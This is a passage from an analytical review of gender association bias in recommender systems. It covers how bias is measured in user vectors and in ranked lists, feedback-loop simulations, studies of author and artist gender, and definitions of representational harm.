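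The relationship did not hold when the researchers compared different models. At the same representation AUC, a version designed to hide group membership often gave more neutral lists than the ordinary model. The methods for hiding it also differed. In synthetic data with fairly similar groups, altering users' histories and filtering the vectors gave about equally neutral lists, although representation AUC was about 0.04 higher with altered histories. On MovieLens, filtering gave the more neutral lists relative to representation AUC. Someone choosing between models by representation AUC could therefore pick the one with less neutral lists.

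### Why a list can reveal less than a vector

A vector can contain information that doesn't affect the order of the items. In the four-user table, every song has the same first number, 1.414, so a user's first number raises or lowers the predictions for all four songs equally. If women played more music than men overall, this number would reveal gender but leave the ranking unchanged. Other differences may affect only items too far down the ranking to reach the top 40.

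A low recommendation AUC can also mean that the classifier missed a signal in the lists. Vassøy and colleagues tested their neural networks on artificial lists where just averaging the items' ratios would have given an AUC of about 0.6. After they added a few irrelevant numbers to each item, the networks routinely failed to beat chance on lists of ten or more items. The networks also became unreliable when the smaller group made up less than 22.5% of users. The smaller age group in MovieLens makes up 23.6%, just above this level.

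For this reason, Vassøy and colleagues recommend trusting whichever method gives the higher AUC, however simple it is. They can't rule out that an ideal classifier would recover as much information from some models' lists as from their vectors. An AUC near 0.5 on MovieLens therefore means that neither of their methods could find much, but it doesn't show that the lists are the same for both groups.

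Other ways of comparing lists can give different results from recommendation AUC. The researchers also counted how often each item was recommended to each group, took each group's 40 most frequent items, and compared the two rankings with a measure that runs from −1 for no items in common to 1 for identical rankings. Random recommendations did very well on recommendation AUC but scored −1, the worst possible, on this comparison because, with thousands of items to draw from, the groups' most frequent items differed by chance. Recommending the most popular items did very well on this comparison but poorly on recommendation AUC.

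### Is representation AUC an upper bound?

Vassøy and colleagues state that representation AUC "will always be an upper bound" of recommendation AUC. There is a good argument that this holds for the best possible classifiers, because anyone who can guess gender from a list can also guess it from the vector, by first using the vector to produce the list. Resheff and colleagues proved a similar result for information, but only for outputs that depend on the user through the vector alone.

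Measured values can break this rule because real classifiers aren't the best possible. The researchers used a neural network for the lists but logistic regression for the vectors, which can find only linear patterns. In the example with women at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and men at (0, 1) and (0, −1), every linear classifier has an AUC of exactly 0.5, while the lists reveal gender perfectly. Real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but a non-linear classifier might have reached an AUC above 0.6 on the MovieLens vectors.

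The argument also fails if the list depends on something besides the vector. The recommenders in the study, like many others, leave out items the user has already consumed, so the list also depends on the user's history. Suppose a system recommends the most popular film to everyone who hasn't seen it, and 80% of women but 20% of men have seen it. The film then appears on 80% of men's lists and 20% of women's. Guessing "man" whenever it appears gives an AUC of 0.8, although the system has no user vectors and applies the same rule to everyone.

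The median ratio can also mislead here. More women than men have seen the film, so judging by its ratio, we would expect the people who receive it to be women, but most of them are men. Vassøy and colleagues found this reversal in their synthetic data when the groups' tastes partly overlapped. The median ratio gave the popularity system an AUC below 0.5, while the neural network learned the true pattern and scored above 0.5, so their own results contradict the word "always".

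Even a recommender that ignored demographics would produce lists that reveal them, as long as people's histories reveal them and the system never repeats an item. An auditor could compute the lists before and after removing consumed items to see how much of the difference comes from the removal. In a large company, later ranking stages that use other user features weaken the supposed bound further.

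### Perfect scores on familiar users

Some earlier studies report a representation AUC of 0.5 on MovieLens, where the best model from Vassøy and colleagues got down to only about 0.6. Vassøy and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were tested. In most studies, the recommender's training data includes the test users and their gender or age. The recommender can then learn to remove the attribute from each of those users' vectors individually, without learning anything that works for new users. An AUC of 0.5 can also come from a classifier that has memorised its training examples and guesses at random on everyone else.

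Vassøy and colleagues base this explanation on their experience and don't rerun the earlier studies, but the explanation fits the 2018 experiment. Resheff and colleagues held out one film per user, so the recommender had trained on every user. A score of 0.5 on users it trained on can still be an achievement for a service whose members rarely change, but it gives little assurance about new users.

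### The same problem in language processing

Language researchers had already asked whether bias in word vectors predicts bias in the systems that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this for bias measured by WEAT in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made many versions of the same word vectors with different amounts of bias, either by changing the balance of the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. They then used each version to train systems for two tasks. The first was working out whom a pronoun refers to, where a biased system makes more mistakes about, say, a female farmer. The second was detecting hate speech, where a biased system works better for posts aimed at one group than at another.

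They found no correlation that held across tasks, languages and types of word vector. The clearest link, a moderate one for pronouns, appeared with only one of the two methods for training word vectors. They found no consistent relationship for hate speech in Spanish. They concluded that researchers should measure bias in the application itself.

Katô and Miyao (2024) replied in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the metrics being compared often measured different biases. One WEAT test measures whether mathematics is closer to male words than the arts are, whereas the pronoun task concerns occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of word vectors, applying WEAT to the occupations from the pronoun task. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the original WEAT words.

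Better measurement may not be the only reason for the improvement. Katô and Miyao also used the occupation words to decide which vectors to move, so in the matched experiment they directly manipulated the words that both tests relied on. Even then, a system with a WEAT score of zero was still biased, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped, and no correlation exceeded 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because whether a post is hateful depends on more than its individual words.

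Newer work on language models is also divided over whether internal bias is related to bias in applications. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between the two disappeared when the researchers measured internal bias on a different data set. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail* (2026) offers one explanation. Simple classifiers detected bias with an AUC of 1.0 on artificial test sentences, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. By contrast, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure before and after adapting models to a task and found that bias can carry over. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) found that a measure of changes in a model's internal vectors correlated with the model's behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks studied.

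*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a particularly wide gap between models' associations and their decisions. The study asked eight language models to estimate the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then to assess applicants who had identical qualifications but different surnames. Seven of the models rated elite surnames significantly higher in status than common ones, by up to 62 points out of 100. Yet elite surnames had almost no effect on the assessments. For five models, the effect was reliably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations.

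Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation is weak evidence on whether stronger associations lead to larger effects. More informatively, a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions. Abdullah X measured associations by questioning the models, so this finding isn't directly about vectors.

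Associations in the vectors affect a latent factor recommender's scores more directly. If it scores items by dot product, the dot-product version of the association score equals the gap between the groups' average predicted scores. But a gap in scores affects the list only if it moves an item across the cut-off. Suppose an item needs a score of 4 to reach anyone's top 40. A song that scores 3 with every woman and 2 with every man reaches nobody. One that scores 4.01 with every woman and 3.99 with every man reaches all the women and none of the men, though its gap is a fiftieth as large.

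## Whether recommenders strengthen the patterns they learn

A recommender could give women and men lists that differ more than their own choices do, because a cut-off can turn a tiny gap in scores into completely different recommendations. It could also blur real differences in taste. Researchers test for both effects by comparing what a group chose in the data with what the system recommends to that group. The podcast study couldn't show whether either effect occurred, because Beattie and colleagues measured only the vectors.

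### Measuring the change

Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, defined the usual measure. Let $p$ be the share of a group's choices in the data that belong to a given category, and $r$ that category's share of the group's recommendations. Bias disparity is the relative change from one to the other:

$$\text{bias disparity} = \frac{r - p}{p}$$

If a genre makes up 60% of women's plays and 75% of their recommendations, the disparity is (0.75 − 0.60)/0.60 = 0.25. A disparity of zero means the genre's share of recommendations matches its share of plays, and −1 means the genre is never recommended.

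The same change gives the remaining genres a different disparity, −0.375, because their combined share falls from 40% to 25%. Small categories can have very large disparities. A rise from 5% to 10%, for example, gives a value of 1.

Bias disparity also describes only one group at a time. Suppose men's share for the same genre rises from 40% to 70%, while women's rises from 60% to 75%. Men's disparity is 0.75 and women's is 0.25, but the gap between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5. A recommender amplifies a group difference only if this gap grows, so an auditor needs to report the gap as well as the two disparities.

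### How lists exaggerate or flatten tastes

A variation on the four-user table shows how both can happen. Suppose there are three women and one man, with the same play counts. Songs A and B make up 75% of the women's plays and 25% of the man's. The system recommends two songs to each person.

A model with two factors reproduces every play count exactly, but the gap still grows from 50 points to 100 because the model recommends A and B to the women and C and D to the man. Each list has room only for the songs with the highest scores, and a song with three plays always ranks above a song with one.

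A model with one factor has to fit everyone with the same pattern. The best fit predicts that the man will play A and B 2.0 times each and C and D 1.1 times each, but he actually played A and B once each and C and D three times each. The model now recommends A and B to everyone, so the gap is zero. The women's disparity for A and B is 0.33, while the man's disparity for C and D is −1. Real models have many more factors, but far fewer factors than users, so they favour broad patterns over the tastes of a small group.

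Tsintzou and colleagues found both effects in artificial data with 1,000 users and 1,000 items. They used a nearest-neighbour recommender, which has no learned vectors and suggests what the most similar users chose. They split the users into two equal groups with opposite favourite categories. When up to 60% of a group's choices came from its favourite category, that category's share of the ten recommendations stayed the same or fell. Above 60% it rose sharply, and at 80% each group received only items from its favourite category. The items the system could have recommended were less skewed than the final lists, which suggests that much of the amplification came from the ranking.

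Group size mattered too. When both groups gave 70% of their choices to their favourites, a group with no more than 30% of the users received recommendations with a smaller share of its favourite than it had chosen. When one group had no preference, it received more of the other group's favourite, and the other group's recommendations became even more skewed.

### Viewers' gender and film genres

The experiments on film genres concern an attribute of the users, their gender. Tsintzou and colleagues took the 981 men and 278 women in MovieLens 1M who had rated at least 90 action or romance films, and applied the same nearest-neighbour method. In the table below, 1 means that a group chose a genre, or was recommended it, in proportion to the genre's share of the films. The bias disparity is in brackets.

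| | Action, data → recommendations | Romance, data → recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.39 → 1.67 (0.20) | 0.58 → 0.28 (−0.51) |
| Women | 0.97 → 1.14 (0.17) | 1.03 → 0.85 (−0.17) |

The women slightly preferred romance but received more action recommendations. The gap between men and women for action still grew, from 0.42 to 0.53, because the men's lists shifted even further toward action.

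Tsintzou and colleagues got similar results when they kept only 278 randomly chosen men, and they conclude that the imbalance between the groups wasn't the cause. The imbalance may still have contributed, since the women's disparity for action fell from 0.17 to 0.11. The remaining disparity fits the results on artificial data, where a group with weak preferences took on those of a group with strong ones.

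Lin, Sonboli and colleagues (2019), in *Crank up the volume*, compared eight algorithms on almost the same data. Action made up 72% of the men's choices and 50% of the women's. Both nearest-neighbour methods recommended more action to each group than they had chosen. Two latent factor models, BiasedMF and SVD++, instead moved the men's lists to about half action and half romance, which nearly removed the difference between the groups.

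These two models were poor recommenders, so their results are weak evidence that matrix factorisation dampens group differences. On a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.20 and 0.17, while recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 0.48. The data contained 468 action and 436 romance films, so choosing films at random would also have produced lists that were about half action. Lin and colleagues report that tuning the models for accuracy didn't change the pattern, but the tuned models were still far less accurate than the popularity list.

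WRMF, a more accurate latent factor model with a score of 0.51, instead stayed close to the overall balance of genres in the data. It recommended slightly more action to men than they had chosen and slightly less to women, which amplified the group difference by a small amount. For the ten men who had watched action but no romance, WRMF and BPR, the most accurate model at 0.62, recommended only action, while BiasedMF and SVD++ also recommended romance.

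### Authors' and artists' gender

Other studies test whether recommenders favour work by men, which concerns the creator's gender. A book by a woman can have mostly male readers, so these results don't show whether the vectors associate items with female or male users.

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) sampled 1,000 readers each from Amazon, BookCrossing and Goodreads, all with at least five books by authors of known gender, and generated 50 recommendations for each reader. The table, from the study's 2019 preprint, shows the average share of books by women among those with a known author gender. The algorithms treated any rating or other interaction as a sign of interest.

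| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' own histories | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Matrix factorisation (ALS) | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Matrix factorisation (BPR) | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, by item | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, by user | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |

Matrix factorisation changed women's average share by less than 4% of its original value in all six cases. The item-based method had the largest effects, reducing women's share on Amazon and increasing it on the other two sites.

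The results were less consistent when the algorithms learned from star ratings. On Goodreads, the two nearest-neighbour methods reduced women's share from 45.3% to 40.0% and 36.4%. The lowest share overall, 28.6%, came from matrix factorisation on BookCrossing. But that model recommended only 69 different books to 1,000 readers, and Ekstrand and Kluver left it out of their further analysis because it wasn't personalising at all.

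The average can stay the same even when recommendations change for individual readers. Ekstrand and Kluver therefore estimated how strongly the gender balance of a reader's history predicted the balance of their recommendations. On their scale, 1 means that differences between readers carry over in full and 0 means that they disappear. Most algorithms scored above 0.5 when trained on interactions, and lower when trained on star ratings.

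Ekstrand and Kluver also write that women's share of books was more consistent across every recommender's lists than across readers' histories, but their figures show an exception for BPR on Goodreads. The standard deviation of women's share there was 0.27 across readers' histories and 0.32 across the BPR lists. BPR may have increased the differences between readers without changing the average. Some of the extra spread could also be chance, because the researchers knew the author's gender for only about a third of the books on Goodreads.

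In *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020) tested recommenders on two sets of Last.fm listening records in which about 82% of the artists with a known gender were male. Every algorithm amplified the imbalance, recommending a larger share of male artists than listeners had played. This held for female and male listeners when each group was analysed separately. The increase was largest for the algorithm that recommended the most popular artists, and smallest for matrix factorisation and a nearest-neighbour method.

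To test whether the algorithms favoured men as such, the researchers repeated the experiment with listeners whose artists were more than 60% women. The recommendations now favoured women. The nearest-neighbour method amplified whichever gender was in the majority, while matrix factorisation stayed closer to the listeners' balance. This supports the idea that the algorithms amplify the majority taste in their data, although only 100 listeners in one data set and 400 in the other met the 60% threshold.

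For each listener, the system chose five artists from ten that the researchers had held out from that listener's history, so it ranked only artists the listener already played. It might have favoured men either more or less strongly if it had chosen from the whole catalogue.

Daniil (2026), in *Bias in book recommendation*, audited the recommender used by Danish public libraries, which suggests books similar to a given title and makes the same suggestions to everyone. It strongly favoured popular books and so underrepresented writers of less popular nationalities. Changing the settings reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Daniil also repeated three earlier studies of popularity bias and found that the results depended on the data, the algorithm, how the researchers grouped users and, in particular, how they evaluated the recommendations. The film, book and music results may therefore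 differ as much because of how the experiments were done as because of the subject.

### Retraining on the system's own recommendations

People act on recommendations, and the system later learns from what they did. This feedback loop could turn a small amplification into a large one. Suppose a genre has a share $s$ of a group's $N$ recorded plays, and a share $a$ of $K$ new plays that come from recommendations. Its share in the next round of training data is

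$$s' = s + \frac{K}{N+K}\,(a - s)$$

Adding ten plays with a 75% share to 100 plays with a 60% share raises the overall share to 61.4%. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues use the same reasoning in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) to argue that popularity bias grows with each round.

But $a$ is the share among the recommendations people accept, which can differ from the share they receive. If a woman gets 15 songs from the genre and five others, and plays three of the 15 and two of the five, $a$ is 60% and the data don't change, even though the list was skewed. The outcome of a simulated loop therefore depends heavily on how researchers make the simulated users respond.

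Tsintzou and colleagues ran a recommendation loop on their artificial groups for five rounds. Users accepted about 70% of recommendations and were more likely to accept items with higher scores. Starting shares below 60% fell, those at 60% stayed about the same, and larger ones rose. As a result, groups with strong opposite tastes became even more different.

Mansoury and colleagues found the opposite when they compared women and men. They ran 20 rounds on MovieLens 1M with a latent factor model (BPR), a nearest-neighbour method and a list of the most popular films. Popularity bias grew with all three, but the genre profiles of women and men became much more alike. The women's profiles changed more than the men's. They moved towards the initial average of all users, which mostly reflected the men's profiles because men had supplied three quarters of the ratings.

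In this simulation, a film's chance of acceptance depended only on its position in the list. A user who had never watched a horror film was as likely as a horror fan to accept one ranked first. If everyone accepts the same popular films, their profiles will converge. The women also started with fewer ratings than the men, about 144 each compared with 174, so each added film changed their profiles more. Mansoury and colleagues stress that they measured a change in how the system represents people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

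The two loops also differ in their data and group sizes, so the acceptance rule may not be the only reason for their opposite results. Running both rules on the same data would show how much the choice of rule matters.

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran a longer simulation of 50 rounds, with eight algorithms and four data sets. In each round, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and usually rated it highly. Nearly all the algorithms concentrated their recommendations on fewer items over time. On MovieLens 1M and a set of Epinions product ratings, the matrix factorisation model iALS had low popularity bias, while BPR, also a matrix factorisation model, strongly favoured popular items. It would therefore be wrong, or at least too simple, to say that latent factor models in general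 amplify popularity.

Users who choose at random can't resist a skewed list, because on average they accept items in the same proportions as they receive them. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that real loops may be stronger or weaker. They leave measuring differences between women and men to future work.

Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated a feedback loop with music listeners from different countries. Most of the models reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country, and in the long term this affected listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, the most. Some models kept the average shares of local and American music steady but got the balance wrong for particular countries. The study links the two kinds of attribute by comparing the listener's country with the artist's.

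A feedback loop can also create a skew from a nearly even start. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a simulated platform that begins with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. The chance that a new user belongs to a group equals that group's current share of the platform, and the membership ends up skewed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same case study and attributes the result to the loop's dynamics, which follow from the assumption that people join platforms where they find others like themselves.

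These simulations track genres, popularity, nationality or membership. In a dissertation, Beattie examines the vectors themselves and explores how retraining can reinforce attribute association bias and produce feedback loops.

Studies that use historical data don't have to invent users' responses. Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025), in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, train recommenders on successive periods of Goodreads activity and measure how diversity and fairness change, both in what people read and in what the algorithms would have recommended. They also look for changes after Goodreads introduced algorithmic recommendations in 2011, but such changes could have other causes, such as new kinds of readers joining the site. To separate these causes, a platform would have to randomly assign users to different recommenders and follow their choices through several rounds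 of retraining.

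## When an association is a representational harm

A recommender can learn a difference between women and men, and even amplify it, without making anyone worse off. Beattie and colleagues say only that attribute association bias signals a potential for harm, and the level of harm depends heavily on context. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, find that the vast majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define the term.

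### Allocation and representation

The usual definitions of allocative and representational harm go back to a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. A representational harm arises from how a system depicts a group. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) applies the same distinction to problems that arise at any stage of developing a machine learning system. In a 2017 keynote covered by Gizmodo, Crawford described allocative harms as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise.

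Barocas and Wallach later helped make the second idea more precise in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that labels photographs. In the paper's account, such a system causes representational harm when it helps reproduce a harmful social hierarchy, casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. It can do this by stereotyping a group, demeaning it, or erasing it, for example by having labels for Christian objects but none for a menorah. It can also reify a group, which means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. The harm is to the whole group's standing, so it affects every member.

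Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define the harm as a change in how someone thinks or feels about a group, possibly their own, that may lead to injury. They surveyed existing definitions and found that nearly all point to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. Chien and Danks treat such behaviour as evidence of the harm. If a system approves an applicant's loan but labels them a credit risk, there is no allocative harm, though the label may lower the applicant's opinion of themselves.

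If a recommender convinces one girl that football isn't for her, Chien and Danks can count that as a representational harm, but Katzman and colleagues can do so only if it contributes to a lower standing for girls in general.

### What turns an average into a stereotype

"Women on this service play more true crime than men do" describes an average, and listening data can confirm or refute it. A stereotype goes further, although researchers disagree about how far. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, define it as a belief that individuals in a group generally have some trait. They allow that an accurate stereotype may be useful to someone who has no more specific information. Katzman and colleagues instead define a stereotype as an over-generalised belief that reproduces a harmful hierarchy.

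Over-generalising means applying the group's average to a person it doesn't fit. A simple formula shows when a recommender would do this. Suppose it predicts the share of a listener's plays that will be true crime by mixing the average for the listener's group with the listener's own record:

$$\hat p = \frac{k\,\bar p_{\text{group}} + n\,p_{\text{own}}}{k+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of plays on record and $k$ is the weight of the group average. Suppose true crime makes up 60% of women's plays and $k$ is 5. The system predicts 60% for a woman who has just joined, and 12% after she has played 20 items, none of them true crime. Her gender therefore affects the prediction most when she has the fewest plays on record. A model that never receives gender can't apply the women's average to her directly, and in the four-user table such a model gave a woman with the men's tastes the same vector as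 the men.

Labels can do representational harm even if every one of them is correct. Katzman and colleagues describe photo software that tends to label men by their professions and women by their appearance. This pattern suggests that men matter for their work and women for their looks.

Researchers also can't rely on their own sense of which associations are stereotypes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States whether Americans associate various everyday objects with women or men. Only 13 of the 80 objects were judged stereotypical by more than half of the people asked about them. For example, 21 of 23 people said there was a stereotype linking handbags with women, and 12 of 23 said the same of ovens. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier research had treated their association with men as a stereotype.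 When new participants judged a set of 600 objects, 249 qualified as stereotypical.

Participants most often said a stereotype was harmful because it implied that people shouldn't do certain things. One wrote that people look down on a man who cooks dinner. A similar survey on podcast genres would show whether people consider it a stereotype that women like true crime, which can't be determined from audience figures.

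### The argument from vectors to harm

Beattie and colleagues suggest that an association in the vectors may reinforce stereotypes and so cause representational harm later on. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The vectors associate a group with certain items.
2. The association changes what people see.
3. What they see conveys a stereotype or enforces one.
4. This injures them or other people.

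The podcast study supports the first premise, since sports and true crime stayed far apart along the gender direction after the researchers removed gender as an input. One objection is that the vectors only record who listens to what. Chien and Danks similarly argue that a system linking less education with lower creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly, and that removing the link could lead lenders to approve people for loans without the support they need. The photo labels show that a correct association can still reinforce a stereotype, but a high association score alone is not evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues note that some language researchers have included a seemingly harmless statement about Norwegian salmon in a test for stereotypes.

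A gap in scores changes what people see only if it moves an item across the list's cut-off, so the association's effect on recommendations varies between systems. If a woman with a long listening history gets true crime recommendations, they are largely based on what she plays, and she would get them whatever her gender. If her history is short, the system fills the gaps with the tastes of similar users. When those users are mostly women, her recommendations reflect tastes that are common among women but may not be hers.

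A language model that recommends products from a demographic label alone is the extreme case. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to recommend ten products to members of 15 groups defined by race and gender, and collected 15 responses for each group. Distinctive words in the suggestions included "hair", "beard" and "lotion" for Black consumers, "facial", "tea" and "rice" for Asian consumers, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" for white consumers. A classifier distinguished between the racial groups' recommendations with 98% accuracy, even after the researchers had removed explicit references to race and gender from the text.

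The prompt asked why each product would suit the group, which encouraged the model to produce differences. But the model had no purchase history, so these differences can only have come from the group label. A latent factor recommender usually has some data on a user's behaviour. The result therefore shows what happens when group membership is the only information available, but it provides little evidence of how often that is the case for recommenders.

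### Can a private list convey a stereotype?

An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men gives everyone who sees it the impression that doctors are mostly men. On a podcast home page, however, a woman sees only her own recommendations, so she has no way to notice that women get more true crime than men. The argument that such an association is a representational harm seems weakest here, because it is hard to see how a pattern that exists only across millions of screens could convey anything to her.

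One reply is that a list can enforce a stereotype without expressing it. If a system rarely offers sports podcasts to women, fewer women will find one they like, whether or not they know the reason. Chien and Danks count a narrower range of options, such as occupations, hobbies and friendships, as a representational harm. But this harm requires that the person consider a narrower range than they otherwise would have. A catalogue of tens of thousands of podcasts is too large to browse, so every list leaves out nearly all of them, and a list without sports may include something else the listener has never tried.

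Another reply is that the items themselves can contain stereotypes. In *Mirror, Mirror*, Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera (2025) looked for stereotypes about gender, race and religion in the top ten recommendations from a wide range of algorithms. They used film data from MovieLens and book data from Goodreads because children also use services that recommend films and books. Every algorithm frequently recommended items with stereotypes, and gender stereotypes appeared in almost every list. No algorithm was consistently worse than the others. An earlier thesis, *Exploring Children's Exposure to Stereotypes via Recommender Systems* (Al Nahadi, 2023), used the same two data sources and found that certain content-based and deep-learning models were more likely to recommend stereotypical items.

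The finding that "almost every list" contained a stereotype may be less serious than it sounds. If 30% of a catalogue contained a gender stereotype, 97% of lists of ten items chosen at random would include at least one. The stereotypes in the lists may therefore reflect the films and books on offer more than the algorithms. The thesis used machine learning models to detect stereotypes, and their mistakes would add up in the same way. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless item in five would flag 89% of ten-item lists that contained no stereotypes.

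These studies also concern a different problem from attribute association bias. A system could show girls and boys the same films, all full of stereotypes, and have no association with the viewer's gender. It could also show girls more films about female scientists than it shows boys, which would be a strong association but might weaken a stereotype.

### Evidence that exposure injures people

Kay and colleagues' work on image search is the best-known evidence that what a system displays can change beliefs. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for a range of occupations and compared the images for 45 of them with official US employment figures. Their model predicts that about 45% of the images would show women for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men. The gap was larger for some jobs, such as chief executives, where women made up 27% of Americans in the job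 but 11% of the images, according to Langston (2015). There was also some evidence that the results exaggerated the majority gender in each occupation, but it fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06).

To test the effect on beliefs, the researchers asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people search results with an altered gender balance and asked again. On average, people gave the search results about 7% of the weight in their second answer and their first answer the rest. Someone who first guessed 30% and then saw results with 80% women would change their answer to 33.5%.

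The effect is small, and the study doesn't show that it lasts. People waited two weeks before seeing the altered results, then gave their second answer straight afterwards. Kay and colleagues suggest that years of exposure might shift beliefs further, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The result also transfers poorly to recommenders. People can reasonably treat photographs of an occupation as a sample of its workers, but few would treat their podcast recommendations as a sample of what women like.

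Wang and colleagues looked for broader effects and found none that were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They randomly assigned 600 people to view a page of photo search results with one of three kinds of error. Some saw women wrongly returned in a search for a stereotypically female object, such as an oven or a hair dryer. Others saw men wrongly returned for such an object, or women wrongly returned for a neutral object, such as a bowl. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about women and men, their attitudes, and how they labelled and captioned new photographs.

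A single page of errors is a weak test of an effect that supposedly builds up over years. Ovens were also a doubtful choice, because barely half of the earlier participants saw them as a stereotype. Wang and colleagues think long-term observational studies would be more suitable. Until someone does them, the claim that recommendations change beliefs about women and men rests mostly on analogy with other media.

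The evidence that people dislike such errors is better. In one experiment, 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated stereotypical errors 1.06 points more harmful than neutral ones, while men rated them 0.18 points more harmful, which was not significant. In a larger experiment, 300 people rated whether the errors made them upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed, and the difference was 0.67 points for women and 0.33 for men. The errors were pointed out to participants in both experiments, whereas someone using a recommender might never notice a pattern.

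In the larger experiment, men were also more upset by errors that violated a stereotype than by errors that reinforced one, particularly when the system had attributed something like lipstick or a skirt to a man. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that designers should give such reactions less weight. They may be right, but then reported distress isn't enough to determine which associations to correct, because someone also has to judge whether the distress is a good reason to change the system.

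Chien and Danks point out that a tiny change in each person's likelihood of applying for a job could add up to a serious difference for the group. If a recommender reduced that likelihood by a tenth of a percentage point for ten million women, 10,000 fewer would apply. The total depends on the size of the individual effect, which nobody has measured for a latent factor recommender.

### Hard cases

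True crime is a poor candidate for representational harm. The association matches the real audience, the listeners chose the programmes, and it is unclear what hierarchy a liking for true crime would support. Sports podcasts, which the same study linked to men, are more concerning. Chien and Danks cite research in which girls played football worse when they believed that girls were worse at it. If a recommender kept sports podcasts from women who would have enjoyed them, it could slightly reinforce the idea that sport is for men. A service could check whether this is happening by offering sports podcasts to a random sample of women with no history of listening to them and measuring how many keep listening.

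With women's clothing, the association with gender is part of the product. A shop that recommended dresses equally to everyone would be less useful to most customers and wouldn't improve women's standing. Any harm falls on people whose tastes or identity don't match what the system infers. A transgender woman who keeps getting recommendations for men's shirts may feel that the shop has decided her gender for her. Katzman and colleagues treat this denial of self-identification as a harm to the individual, which can become a representational harm if it happens systematically. An association score averages over all women and all men, so it wouldn't detect her problem. Counting complaints wouldn't reliably detect it either, because some people object to men wearing skirts and would be upset by a correct recommendation.

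Lower-paid jobs are different because an accurate average does not excuse the outcome. Suppose 10% of men and 2% of women would click on an advertisement for a well-paid technical job. A system designed to maximise clicks, with 100,000 chances to show the advertisement, will show it only to men if it has no other information about the users. Its prediction about women is correct, but among every 100,000 women, 2,000 who would have been interested never learn of the vacancy. Krause, Göritz and Gratz, in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, accept that recommenders inherently treat users differently but warn that personalisation sometimes turns into discrimination. This harm is allocative, and it occurs even if no one's beliefs about women change.

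Recommendations that reveal someone's sexuality or religion may harm them even when the recommendations are accurate and welcome. A gay man may be glad to get films about gay couples until a relative or colleague looks at his screen. The disclosure harms him, though the films may depict gay people well. Resheff and colleagues raised the risk of onlookers seeing private information for recommendations in general. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 papers, has a separate category for interpersonal harms, which suits this case better than representational or allocative harm.

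Removing the association would protect him from exposure, but the system would also stop recommending the films to him. Katzman and colleagues describe a similar conflict at the blogging site Tumblr, whose ban on "adult content" also removed posts from queer communities. Hiding a group's interests to keep its members safe can also erase the group. Letting users hide or delete parts of their history would avoid this trade-off for those who know about the risk.

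### A vector that nobody sees

An association in a model that no service has yet used isn't a representational harm by the definitions above. Chien and Danks require a change in someone's thoughts or feelings, which an unused model doesn't cause. Katzman and colleagues require an effect on a group's standing. They describe tests that look for social groups inside a model, but they treat a positive result only as a sign that the system may be using group membership inappropriately.

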